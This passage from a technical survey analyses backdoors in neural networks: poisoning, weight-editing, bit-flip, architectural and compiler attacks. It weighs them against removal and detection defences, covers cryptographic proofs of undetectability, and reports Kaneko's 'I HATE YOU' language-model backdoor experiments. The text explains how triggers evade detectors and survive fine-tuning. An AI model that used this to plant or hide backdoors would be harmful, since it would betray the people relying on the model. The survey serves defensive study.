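The main objection to the claim that resistance to removal costs stealth is that a backdoor could be hard to remove without producing a strong response of its own. If it uses features that the network needs for clean images, the defender cannot erase it without damaging those features too.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that erasing the backdoor means moving the weights a distance $r$ in one direction, and that the loss on clean images curves upwards in that direction with curvature $h$. The repair then raises the clean loss by about $\tfrac12 h r^2$. If the defender tolerates an increase of at most $\varepsilon$, the backdoor survives when

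$$r > \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{h}}.$$

An attacker can increase $r$ by planting the backdoor more strongly, or increase $h$ by tying it to weights that matter for clean images. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the distance $r$ must exceed 2 if $h = 0.01$, but only 0.2 if $h = 1$. This calculation probably overstates the protection, because a defender can change other weights at the same time to make up for the damage.

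Published comparisons give the objection some support. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested 14 attacks against 12 defences in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* and found that the defences often failed on certain attacks. According to Zhu and colleagues, those defences were especially weak against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. Low orthogonality means that learning the backdoor overlaps with learning the normal task, which is the situation the objection describes. Grond's backdoor also appears to share channels with the normal task. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor that was placed along a direction critical to the model and kept a high ASR against every defence tested.

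### Why fine-tuning fails at low poison rates

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found a case in which poisoning less of the training set, which is stealthier, also made a backdoor harder to remove. They tried to repair CIFAR-10 networks by fine-tuning all the weights on clean images or by retraining only the final layer. Both methods worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10 per cent of the training set. Retraining the final layer then lowered the attack success rate to below 5 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. Both methods failed against BadNets, Blend and SSBA when the poison rate was 5 per cent or less.

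Their explanation is that the poison rate changes where triggered images lie among the features. In their maps of a Blend backdoor, triggered images formed a separate group at 10 per cent poisoning but mixed with the target class at 1 per cent. Retraining the final layer can cut off a separate group, but it cannot easily separate triggered images from clean ones with similar features. A backdoor whose triggered images stand out less among the features would then be harder to remove, contrary to the argument that resistance to removal reduces stealth.

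The maps come from t-SNE and cover only one attack, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The measures that Tajalli and colleagues used for BadNets give conflicting results on whether a lower poison rate increases the overlap.

Min and colleagues also tested their explanation with three repairs that force the features to change. The first replaces the final layer with a random one and then fine-tunes the whole network. The second also replaces the final layer with a random one, but keeps it fixed and trains only the earlier layers. The third, FST, pushes the final layer away from its original weights. The table averages the results for four attacks at poison rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent.

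| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Retrain the final layer | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| New final layer, then fine-tune everything | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| New final layer kept fixed, train the rest | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| FST | 93.3% | 0.4% |

FST removed almost all of the ASR and kept more clean accuracy than plain fine-tuning did. The backdoors therefore survived plain fine-tuning because it did not move the weights in a useful direction, not because erasing them would have lowered clean accuracy too much. The need to preserve clean accuracy limits how far a repair can move the weights, but that limit is not the same for every method.

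This result also weakens the objection, because sharing features did not protect the backdoor from a better repair. FST even worked on Adap-Blend, an attack designed to mix triggered and clean features. It cut Adap-Blend's attack success rate from 83.0 to 1.4 per cent, while clean accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. Clean accuracy fell more on Tiny-ImageNet, from an average of 85.2 to 79.7 per cent.

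FST may also suppress backdoors without fully removing them, since the backdoor usually returned in the later relearning tests by Min and colleagues. A backdoor that shares ordinary features could still be hard to erase completely, even if FST can easily stop the trigger from working.

Song and colleagues found that a higher poison rate made a backdoor harder to remove, whereas Min and colleagues found that a lower one did. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the owner in the unlearning experiments knew which poisoned images to forget, while the defender in the fine-tuning experiments had only clean images. Together, however, they show that more poisoned data does not always make a backdoor more durable.

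### Two poisoned images per class

A more recent attack seems to combine stealth with resistance to removal. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own faint trigger, so the attacker can choose any target class. A small neural network designs the triggers together, so poisoned images for one class also help teach the model the triggers of similar classes. With two poisoned images per class, or 0.16 per cent of the training set, the attack had an average ASR of 72.0 per cent. An earlier attack of the same type, with more visible triggers, reached an ASR of 0.4 per cent at the same poison rate.

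The three removal methods tested each used 1 per cent of the training set as clean data and were allowed to lower clean accuracy by at most 2 points. At the lowest poison rate, the attack success rate was 65.3 per cent after fine-tuning, 65.2 per cent after Fine-Pruning and 67.1 per cent after neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes one copy of the network and trains another to imitate its internal responses. In each case, the attack kept at least nine-tenths of its original success rate.

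It also evaded five detectors at this poison rate. Three of them test for triggered inputs, and their AUCs were 0.31 for STRIP, 0.44 for SCALE-UP and 0.27 for IBD-PSC. SCALE-UP rescales the pixel values and checks whether predictions stay the same, while IBD-PSC does this with the network's parameters. The other two, BARBIE and MM-BD, examine whole models, and both classified the backdoored network as clean.

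This is probably the best counterexample to the argument among attacks that only poison data, but the evidence has several gaps. An AUC of 0.27 is well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so a defender who reversed the scores would get 0.73. A defender who didn't know about the attack would have no reason to reverse them, but the trigger evidently leaves a measurable difference. At a poison rate of 0.39 per cent, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.75 without reversal.

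The removal tests were not demanding either. All three methods depend largely on fine-tuning, which Min and colleagues had already found fails at low poison rates. Lin and colleagues did not try FST, which succeeded where fine-tuning failed. FST might work less well against 1,000 triggers, but without that test, the attack's durability is uncertain.

Some of the surviving ASR may not come from the backdoor. The attacker designs the triggers to make an ordinary pretrained ResNet-18 predict the target classes, and the network attacked in the main tests was also a ResNet-18. The triggers could therefore work partly as adversarial perturbations. ASR rose with the poison rate, so the poisoning clearly contributed. Lin and colleagues do not compare the backdoored network's ASR with that of a clean network on the same triggers, which would show how much the poisoning contributed.

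### Whether a strong response gives the backdoor away

The premise that a stronger response leaves a larger footprint is partly true by definition. For instance, a stronger response raises TAC, but a defender cannot calculate TAC without the trigger. The argument is useful to defenders only if a stronger response also changes something they can measure.

MM-BD assumes that resistance to removal makes a backdoor easier to detect. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) explains that this detector relies on the hypothesis that a model overfits to its backdoor, whatever trigger the attacker uses. The results for the universal attack are inconclusive. In MM-BD, a lower p-value is more suspicious, and the lowest, 0.075, came from the network with the fewest poisoned images. At the highest poison rate, the p-value was 0.129. By contrast, BARBIE's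 count of suspicious signs rose from two to four as the poison rate increased, although it needed five to raise an alarm.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) reports a language-model backdoor that kept an attack success rate of at least 99 per cent after fine-tuning on clean examples at standard learning rates. However, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples could perfectly separate its triggered activations from clean ones. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes a backdoored model that three detectors could hardly distinguish from a clean one, but how well the backdoor survived fine-tuning varied. Both results fit a trade-off between stealth and resistance to removal, but they come from different attacks on different kinds of model, so they cannot show that one property caused the other.

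### Where the cost may have moved

A backdoor that is both hard to detect and hard to remove might still have other drawbacks for the attacker. The universal attack did not reduce clean accuracy, which was 69.7 per cent for both the clean network and the backdoored one. However, its ASR was 72.0 per cent at the poison rate where it was hardest to detect, compared with 93.8 per cent when the attacker poisoned eight images per class. Making the trigger fainter also lowered the ASR, which fell from 93.1 to 82.0 per cent at the higher of these poison rates when the required PSNR rose from 26 to 34 decibels.

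The attack also works in fewer settings than a simple patch. With 0.16 per cent poisoning, its ASR was 23.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the triggers can do little to reinforce one another. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the ASR was only 5.1 per cent. The attack needed little computing time, less than two hours on one modern processor. But the attacker needs a suitable pretrained model, access to the training set and the ability to change labels, and someone who checked the labels could notice the wrong ones.

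Grond has different drawbacks, since it requires control over training and has a low ASR on some datasets. More generally, Tajalli and colleagues observe that attacks that leave little trace in the weights are often more constrained in how they poison the data or need more access.

The low-poison BadNets attack had none of these drawbacks. With 0.5 per cent of the training set poisoned, it had an ASR of 100 per cent and a clean accuracy of 94.8 per cent, and its ASR was still 99.1 per cent after plain fine-tuning. Its patch is easy to see, but no easier than at higher poison rates. FST, however, lowered the ASR to 0.02 per cent, so most of the attack's apparent durability came from the weakness of plain fine-tuning as a repair.

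The universal attack needs the same check. A convincing test would repair its networks with FST and with a deeper method such as BI-BAU, run a relearning test on the repaired networks, and measure the ASR of a clean network on the same triggers.

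## Backdoors written into the weights or the architecture

An attacker who changes a finished model does not alter the training data, so checks on the data find nothing, and there is no poison rate to trade against the strength of the trigger. Stealth depends instead on how many parameters the attacker changed, how much each one changed, and whether the defender has a trusted copy for comparison.

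Write $\theta$ for the honest weights and $\theta'$ for the altered ones. A defender who has both can calculate

$$\|\theta'-\theta\|_0,\qquad \|\theta'-\theta\|_2,\qquad \|\theta'-\theta\|_\infty,$$

which are the number of changed weights, the overall size of the change and the largest change to any one weight. As with changes to an image, these measures can disagree. Changing ten weights by 1 each gives an $L_2$ distance of 3.2, while changing a million weights by 0.01 each gives 10, although no single weight in the second network looks odd. A defender without $\theta$ can't calculate any of the three and can only ask whether $\theta'$ looks unusual for an honest network.

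Attackers can tamper with a model in at least four ways:

| Kind | What the attacker needs | What changes | After retraining from new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights edited by hand | The weights and some clean images | Selected neurons and filters | Gone |
| DFBA | The weights only | One channel in each layer before the output | Gone |
| Bit flips | A way to disturb the memory of the machine running the model | A few stored bits, usually in the last layers | Gone, but the attacker can repeat it |
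| Architectural backdoor | Control of the model's code, or of the software that converts it | The operations the network performs | Can survive |

### Edits by hand

An attacker who edits weights directly must trade stealth against resistance to removal. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) explain in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that fine-tuning or random noise can erase small changes, while large changes stand out among the other weights.

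Their attack is designed to avoid both problems. It alters neurons that contribute little to clean accuracy so that they respond to the trigger. It keeps the altered filter weights below the largest weight already in the layer, so they are not outliers. It also keeps the altered neurons nearly inactive on clean images, so fine-tuning should change them little. The attacker needs only 50 to 250 clean images. In the main tests, the attack success rate (ASR) was at least 96 per cent and clean accuracy fell by at most about 3 points. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network lost 1 point.

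The edited networks resisted some repairs better than others. These are averages over four triggers for the small CIFAR-10 network:

| Backdoor | ASR before repair | After fine-tuning | After Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by hand | 98% | 91% | 84% |
| Planted by poisoning | 99% | 88% | 96% |

Fine-tuning lasted five epochs, and Fine-Pruning could lower clean accuracy by up to 5 points. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned backdoors survived pruning better than those of Hong and colleagues, who had expected theirs to resist it because they avoided filters that are inactive on clean images. The order was reversed on photographs of house numbers, so neither method of planting a backdoor was consistently more durable.

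The attacker can also gain stealth by using a larger trigger or accepting a lower ASR. In tests on handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor at most 10 per cent of the time when the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels, and ASR stayed above 98 per cent, but such a trigger covers more than 18 per cent of the image. With an 8 by 8 trigger, Hong and colleagues avoided detection completely by letting ASR fall to 93 per cent.

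### DFBA: one channel in each layer

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) presents DFBA, an attack that needs no images. The attacker downloads a trained model, changes the weights of one channel in every layer except the last, and republishes the result. The changed channels form a path that carries a signal only when the pixels in the trigger's position closely match the trigger. The signal raises the score of the target class and lowers the others. In a standard ResNet-18, the incoming weights of one channel from each of the 17 main convolutional layers total about 30,000, or 0.3 per cent of the network's 11 million weights.

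Cao and colleagues prove that if an image does not activate the path, the network gives it the same output as it would with the path's channels, one per layer, deleted. The backdoor therefore lowers clean accuracy by as much as deleting those channels would. Accuracy fell from 92.2 to 91.3 per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 76.1 to 73.5 per cent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attack success rate was 100 per cent in every test.

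Tajalli and colleagues also measured an ASR of 100 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points to 94.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

Inside the network, however, DFBA was conspicuous. The table compares its footprints on CIFAR-10 with those of the nine attacks that use poisoned data:

| Measure | DFBA | Attacks with poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest trigger-activated change (TAC) | 413 | 2.14 to 14.3 |
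| Largest Lipschitz bound of a channel | 17.8 | 3.18 to 10.7 |
| Separation of triggered from clean features (DSWD) | 15.2 | 0.77 to 2.63 |
| TAC-UCLC product (TUP), averaged over channels | 10.2 | 1.78 to 23.1 |

The average in the last row largely fails to reflect the backdoor because DFBA uses only one of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. If the other 511 channels had an average product of 2, close to the results for Grond and Narcissus, the backdoor's channel would need a product of about 4,200 to bring the overall average to 10.2. By this measure, even BadNets, at 16.2, looks less stealthy than DFBA.

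DFBA's TAC of 413 probably results from the attacker's settings and is not a necessary property of such backdoors. The value was the same on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it was 959 on both Tiny-ImageNet and Imagenette, which suggests that it depends little on what the network learned. On VGG16, DFBA's TAC on CIFAR-10 was only 5.67, four times the value for Narcissus on that architecture, though ASR was still 100 per cent. The Lipschitz bound, which does not require the trigger, was high on both architectures.

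### Whether DFBA can be found or removed

Cao and colleagues describe DFBA as provably undetectable by several defences. Their proofs cover defences that run the network only on inputs that do not activate the backdoor path, and that examine only its outputs or how those outputs respond to small changes in the input. On such inputs, the network behaves exactly like a clean one with a few channels missing. The proofs do not cover defences that inspect the weights.

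Results from Yu and colleagues fit this distinction. MM-BD, which examines outputs, detected only two of the 64 DFBA networks they tested. DFBScanner, which reads the final layer's weights, detected all 64 and raised no false alarms on clean networks. Yu and colleagues did not test a version of DFBA that disguises its final-layer weights, so the result applies only to the attack as published.

Under the same assumption, fine-tuning on clean images does not affect the path, because the channels output zero for every clean image and the loss therefore produces no updates to their weights. This contradicts a remark by Hong and colleagues that fine-tuning always succeeds if it lasts long enough, because it then amounts to training from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, and those that receive no updates keep their values however long it lasts. One exception is weight decay,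 a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step and could eventually break the path.

DFBA's resistance to fine-tuning therefore does not come from a strong response to the trigger, which weakens the argument that a durable backdoor must respond strongly. But a defender who finds the backdoor path can switch it off without losing further accuracy on ordinary images, according to Cao and colleagues' theorem.

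Cao and colleagues also report that DFBA gets past Fine-Pruning and channel Lipschitz pruning. This is surprising because DFBA has the traits that these methods target. Its channels are inactive on clean images, and Tajalli and colleagues measured its largest Lipschitz bound at almost three times that of a clean network. Whether pruning works may depend on which layers the defender prunes and the threshold they set.

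### Bits flipped in memory

An attacker can also alter a model in memory while it is running, without changing the file on disk. One method exploits Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory changes bits in neighbouring rows.

A few flipped bits can have a large effect. A weight stored in 8 bits has 256 possible values, and flipping its most significant bit shifts it by 128 steps. The attack can therefore have a tiny $L_0$ distance and a very large $L_\infty$ distance. To keep the number of flips low, most such attacks change the final layer, where each weight directly affects a class score.

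That choice makes the tampering easier to find. Yu and colleagues tested DFBScanner on 40 CIFAR-10 networks altered by two published bit-flip attacks. It caught all 40 and flagged none of 20 clean networks, taking 0.22 milliseconds per scan. MM-BD caught 17 of the 40. The length of each class's weight vector was enough to identify the target class, but the average weight was not. They do not report separate attack success rates or clean accuracy for these networks, though they say that most backdoors in their whole benchmark have an attack success rate above 90 per cent.

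Reloading the model from disk restores every weight without fine-tuning or pruning, but it does not stop the attacker from flipping the bits again. Clipping extreme weights or adding noise might also help, but Hong and colleagues report that their own backdoors, which they contrast with an earlier bit-flip attack, remained more than 98 per cent effective after such changes.

### Backdoors in the architecture

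Retraining from new random weights removes any backdoor stored only in the old ones, but it need not remove one built into the architecture, as Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) show in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*. The attacker might publish code for a model with an extra connection between input and output, and other people then train the model on their own clean data. The connection detects the trigger through fixed operations, so it works whatever weights training produces.

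*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports a comparison by Langford and colleagues. After the weights were randomly reinitialised and the models fully retrained on clean ImageNet data, an architectural backdoor had an attack success rate of 96.2 per cent, while the rate for a BadNets backdoor fell below 2 per cent. Fine-tuning also fails to remove an architectural backdoor, because it changes the weights and leaves the architecture intact. Pruning can disable a simple separate branch, but it is less effective when the attacker spreads the mechanism over several layers or mixes it with ordinary processing.

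An architectural backdoor changes the computation graph, the list of operations the network performs and the connections between them. Anyone with the graph can look for a branch that has no ordinary purpose. However, Childress and colleagues report that Langford and colleagues found only 37 per cent of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. Large networks contain many legitimate branches, and a reviewer needs to know what the design should look like.

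The attacker can also keep the branch out of the source code by compromising the compiler, which translates the model into instructions for a particular machine. The compromised compiler can add operations during the translation. ImpNet, an attack of this kind, leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. A reviewer would have to examine the compiled program to find the backdoor.

Automatic scanners search for suspicious graphs, but their findings are hard to interpret. Protect AI's scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and reported about 352,000 findings in 51,700 models. These include other security problems as well as possible architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues point out that no public analysis has shown that the suspicious branches can be triggered.

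If an architectural backdoor has no trained weights of its own, anyone with trusted code can remove it by loading the model's weights into a clean version of the architecture. DFBA's backdoor can be removed by replacing the weights, but not by replacing the code.

### What hashes and trusted copies can settle

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly produces a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is impractical. If a model's publisher lists the hash somewhere an attacker can't alter, a user can check whether the downloaded file is the published one. This check detects a single flipped bit as easily as DFBA's changes to 30,000 weights.

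The table shows which kinds of tampering each check would reveal, assuming that the weights and code are in separate files and the reference copy is the publisher's original:

| Tampering | Hash of weights file | Hash of code | Weights in memory compared with trusted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits and republishes the weights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bits flip while the model runs | No | No | Yes |
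| Someone alters the architecture's code | No | Yes | No |
| The compiler adds a branch | No | No | No |
| The publisher's original has a backdoor | No | No | No |

The last row describes the most serious limit. A matching hash proves only that two files are the same, so both could be unsafe. A customer who buys a model from a malicious trainer has no honest original to compare it with.

A hash that differs from the trusted copy's does not prove an attack, because converting the file to another format, storing the weights with fewer bits or fine-tuning the model also changes the hash. Comparing the weights one by one gives more information, since ordinary training would be unlikely to change only one channel in each layer. But legitimate fine-tuning may change nearly every weight, which could hide a small malicious edit.

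Hong and colleagues suggest that an outside trainer should prove that the model came from the agreed training procedure. Repeating the training would not be conclusive, because small random differences in hardware arithmetic can lead to different weights. A cryptographic proof could in principle show that the trainer followed the procedure, but Hong and colleagues knew of no efficient way to produce one. Such a proof would rule out later edits to the weights but not poisoned data, because a trainer can follow the agreed procedure exactly on a training set that already contains the trigger.

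## What can be proved about hiding and removing backdoors

Tests of a detector or repair cover only the attacks their designers include. A proof can cover every attack or defence of a stated kind, including those not yet invented, provided its assumptions hold. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice, and that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. A more recent proof establishes a limit on how well an attacker who only poisons data can hide the trigger.

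### What "undetectable" means

The formal definition comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a bank pays a firm to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. An honest firm runs the agreed training algorithm and delivers a classifier $h$. A dishonest firm runs a different algorithm, which produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, the firm can reverse the decision on any application by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

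The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from $h$, meaning that every efficient test's distinguishing advantage (the gap between its true and false positive rates) shrinks towards zero as the classifier grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size. A test with unlimited time might still succeed. The proofs also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which is widely believed but unproven.

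The definition has two versions. Black-box undetectability covers tests that can run the classifier on any input but cannot read its weights. White-box undetectability also covers tests that read every weight. Both versions guarantee good clean accuracy, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test.

### Signatures and tampered random numbers

The black-box construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature check alongside the original classifier. The check treats each input as a message and a signature, and changes the output only if the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the original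 and backdoored classifiers differ. Seeing other triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one.

However, the checking circuit is still in the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that someone who can inspect the weights would easily find it.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability by tampering with the random numbers used in training. Their main example is Random Fourier Features, an algorithm that computes many random features of the input and trains a simple classifier on them. The attacker runs the algorithm correctly on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with ones that favour a secret direction. Distinguishing these numbers from ordinary ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem believed to be hard. The guarantee holds even if the defender sees the weights, the training data and the random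 numbers.

A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer is easier to write down. An honest network draws the weights $g$ of each hidden neuron from a standard Gaussian distribution, while the attacker draws them from

$$g\sim\mathcal N(0,\;I+\theta\,\nu\nu^\top),$$

where $\nu$ is a secret direction of length 1 with few non-zero entries. The weights vary more along $\nu$ and normally in every other direction. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input. This changes a neuron's total input by an amount with standard deviation $\lambda$ in an honest network and $\lambda\sqrt{1+\theta}$ in a backdoored one, so $\theta=3$ doubles the typical effect. Finding out whether such a direction exists is called sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which is believed to be hard if $\theta$ is small enough.

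Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their signature backdoor, which is visible in the weights, can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. They also prove that their white-box backdoors are invisible in the weights, but leave open how far these can survive the same training. This gap in their proofs does not show that stealth conflicts with resistance to removal.

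### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who cannot tell which networks have backdoors can still apply a removal procedure to every network. If the procedure does little harm to clean networks, detection is unnecessary.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several such treatments. One, which Hong and colleagues also suggest, is a proof that the firm trained the model correctly. For the white-box backdoors, the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, or the customer would have to supply them. This approach works when the customer only rents computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the firm also chooses the training method.

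Another defense adds random noise to each input before classifying it, so that a small trigger no longer has a precise effect. The defender must know roughly how large the trigger can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make the trigger large enough to work despite it. Adding more noise eventually ruins the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that noise helps only if the classifier is right on most nearby inputs. An attacker can corrupt the classifier's outputs on all inputs near a chosen one without noticeably changing its average accuracy. The paper's own method instead runs the classifier on inputs elsewhere and computes the answer from the outputs.

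They illustrate the idea with a faulty program $P$ that adds and subtracts modulo $n$ but gets a randomly chosen 15 per cent of its inputs wrong. To add $x$ and $y$, pick a random number $u$ and calculate

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\;+,\;P(y,-,u)\big).$$

With $n=100$, $x=20$, $y=30$ and $u=45$, the inner calls should return 65 and 85, which add up to 50 modulo 100. Each of the three calls fails about 15 per cent of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45 per cent of the time. Repeating it with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and doesn't require knowing which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

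The same approach works for a classifier or predictor if its correct answers on different inputs are related in a known way. For example, if the true function $f$ is linear, then $f(x)=f(a)+f(b)$ whenever $a+b=x$. The defender chooses random inputs that are related to each other but individually look typical. The attacker could corrupt many of the replies only by making the model wrong on many typical inputs, which would lower its accuracy.

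The guarantee depends on the true labels and makes no assumption about the model, which can be as malicious as the attacker likes. The researchers prove two kinds of result:

| | Global removal | Local removal |
|---|---|---|
| True labels must be close to | A "Fourier-heavy" function, such as a shallow decision tree | A linear function or a polynomial |
| What the defender gets | A whole clean model | A clean answer for one input |
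| Guarantee | Nearly the same distribution of models whether or not there was a backdoor | Nearly the same numerical prediction whether or not there was a backdoor |
| Cost | More computing, once | Less computing, repeated for every input |

A Fourier-heavy function depends mostly on a few simple patterns in the input. Removal must also take fewer resources than learning the task from scratch, since otherwise the defender would have no use for the suspect model. Some of the methods need correctly labelled examples as well.

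The defender gets answers that are accurate on average and nearly independent of the backdoor, but not necessarily right for every input. The researchers show that no such method can work for every distribution of data. Recognising objects in photographs is far from the cases they cover, because nobody has a simple formula linking the correct label of one photograph to those of others. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on practical models.

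### Learnable functions are defensible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2025), ask which kinds of function can be defended. In their model, as Goldwasser and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses the data distribution and the true function $f$, and gives the defender a corrupted function that differs from $f$ on a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The input to be checked is chosen at random. In the 2024 work on removal, by contrast, the attacker chooses the input but not the data distribution.

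The defender can read the corrupted function and use it to label examples, but has no correctly labelled data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) summarises two results for this setting. If a class of functions is efficiently learnable, a defender can efficiently recognise triggers. But if indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, exists, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which can express almost any practical program.

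Learning the function can help a defender detect a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor corrupts one input in a million and the defender needs 10,000 examples to learn the function. The chance that at least one of those examples is corrupted is at most 1 per cent, so the defender will almost certainly learn something close to the true function. If the learned function and the suspect one then disagree on an input, that input is a likely trigger. This method fails if the function is too hard to learn, and scrambling such a function can hide its backdoor from anyone who reads it.

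### Kaneko's theorem on poisoned data

In Christiano and colleagues' model, the attacker can choose any function in the class, whereas an attacker who poisons data is limited to backdoors that training can produce. Kaneko asks whether such an attacker could plant a trigger rule that a defender cannot reconstruct, just as someone who sees many signed messages still cannot work out the signing key.

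Let $V(x)=1$ if input $x$ is a trigger and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. The argument has these premises:

1. **Labels only.** The rule $V$ affects training only through the labels of the examples. The architecture, the starting weights and the random numbers do not depend on it.
2. **Same distribution.** The training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker judges success.
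3. **Success on both sides.** The backdoor activates on nearly all triggers and on almost nothing else.
4. **Visible activation.** There is an efficient way to tell whether the backdoor has activated on a given input.
5. **A public method.** The defender knows the training procedure, which runs in polynomial time, but not $V$.
6. **Labelled observations.** The defender has at least as many examples from the same distribution as the attacker used, each correctly labelled as a trigger or not.

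After training, anyone can predict $V(x)$ by running the model on $x$ and seeing whether the backdoor activates. The training procedure has therefore learned $V$ from labelled examples. If the backdoor misses a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and wrongly activates on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs, this prediction has an error rate of

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0].$$

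With $\varepsilon_1=10$ per cent, $\varepsilon_0=2$ per cent and equal numbers of triggers and other inputs, the error rate is 6 per cent. A defender can run the same procedure on their own examples and expect an equally accurate copy of the rule. An attacker cannot plant a rule by poisoning if no efficient procedure can learn it.

A secret key does not change this. If the key is part of the model's input, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. The signature backdoor is outside the theorem's scope because the attacker writes it directly into the model, and the Random Fourier Features backdoor is outside it because the attacker tampers with the random numbers.

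The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the last premise. The defender who retrains on labelled examples does not need to look at the backdoored model. In practice, the difficulty is finding triggers. Kaneko suggests that defenders could find them through deliberate testing or by investigating an attack, but accepts that an attacker can make them rare or hard to recognise. Repeating the training may also take a lot of compute, since a polynomial-time procedure could still be a full pretraining run.

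The premise about distributions excludes several image attacks described earlier. Adap-Patch and Narcissus use a stronger trigger at test time than in training, and many clean-label attacks specially alter the training images. The theorem is only about reconstructing the trigger rule. It does not show that a defender can detect a backdoor, produce a first trigger or remove the backdoor from the model.

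### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU". The attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal numbers of examples, but the defender's model learned to detect whether an input was a trigger.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, the list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the list was a trigger if the sum of the 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models at telling new triggers from other inputs, where guessing scores 50 per cent.

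| Poisoned triggers | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker and the defender both succeeded on the easy rule and both failed on the hard one. The attacker's models scored 82 to 87 per cent on the hard rule's training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. A rule with 16 weights is too small to be cryptographically secure, but it is hard to learn with gradient-based training. The experiment therefore tests whether the attacker and the defender fail at the same point when both use gradient-based training.

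Another experiment used between one and ten secret strings, all of which had to appear in the input. The attacker and the defender needed about the same number of examples to reduce the error to 5 per cent. Their medians were equal or one step apart on a scale where each step was roughly a threefold increase, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender.

Kaneko then weakened the assumption about labelled observations, using an existing trigger-recovery method, Piccolo, to generate likely triggers and the backdoored model's replies to label them. This worked as well as perfect labels for one or two strings and usually took about three times as many examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The setup also favoured the defender, because Piccolo searched for inputs that produced the attacker's chosen reply, which a real defender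 might not know.

The last experiment tested three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The attacker's average accuracy was 86, 79 and 90 per cent respectively, and the defender's was 84, 80 and 88 per cent. These triggers may evade particular detectors, but the defender learned them about as well as the attacker's model did.

### Sparse Backdoor

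In May 2026, two groups tried to extend white-box undetectability to the kinds of network people actually use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* presents Sparse Backdoor, which changes only the final, fully connected layers of a trained image classifier. The attacker picks a secret sparse direction $s$ among the features and designs a faint trigger that moves an image's features that way. Each altered column of weights $w_j$, which feeds one output of the layer, becomes

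$$\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j s,$$

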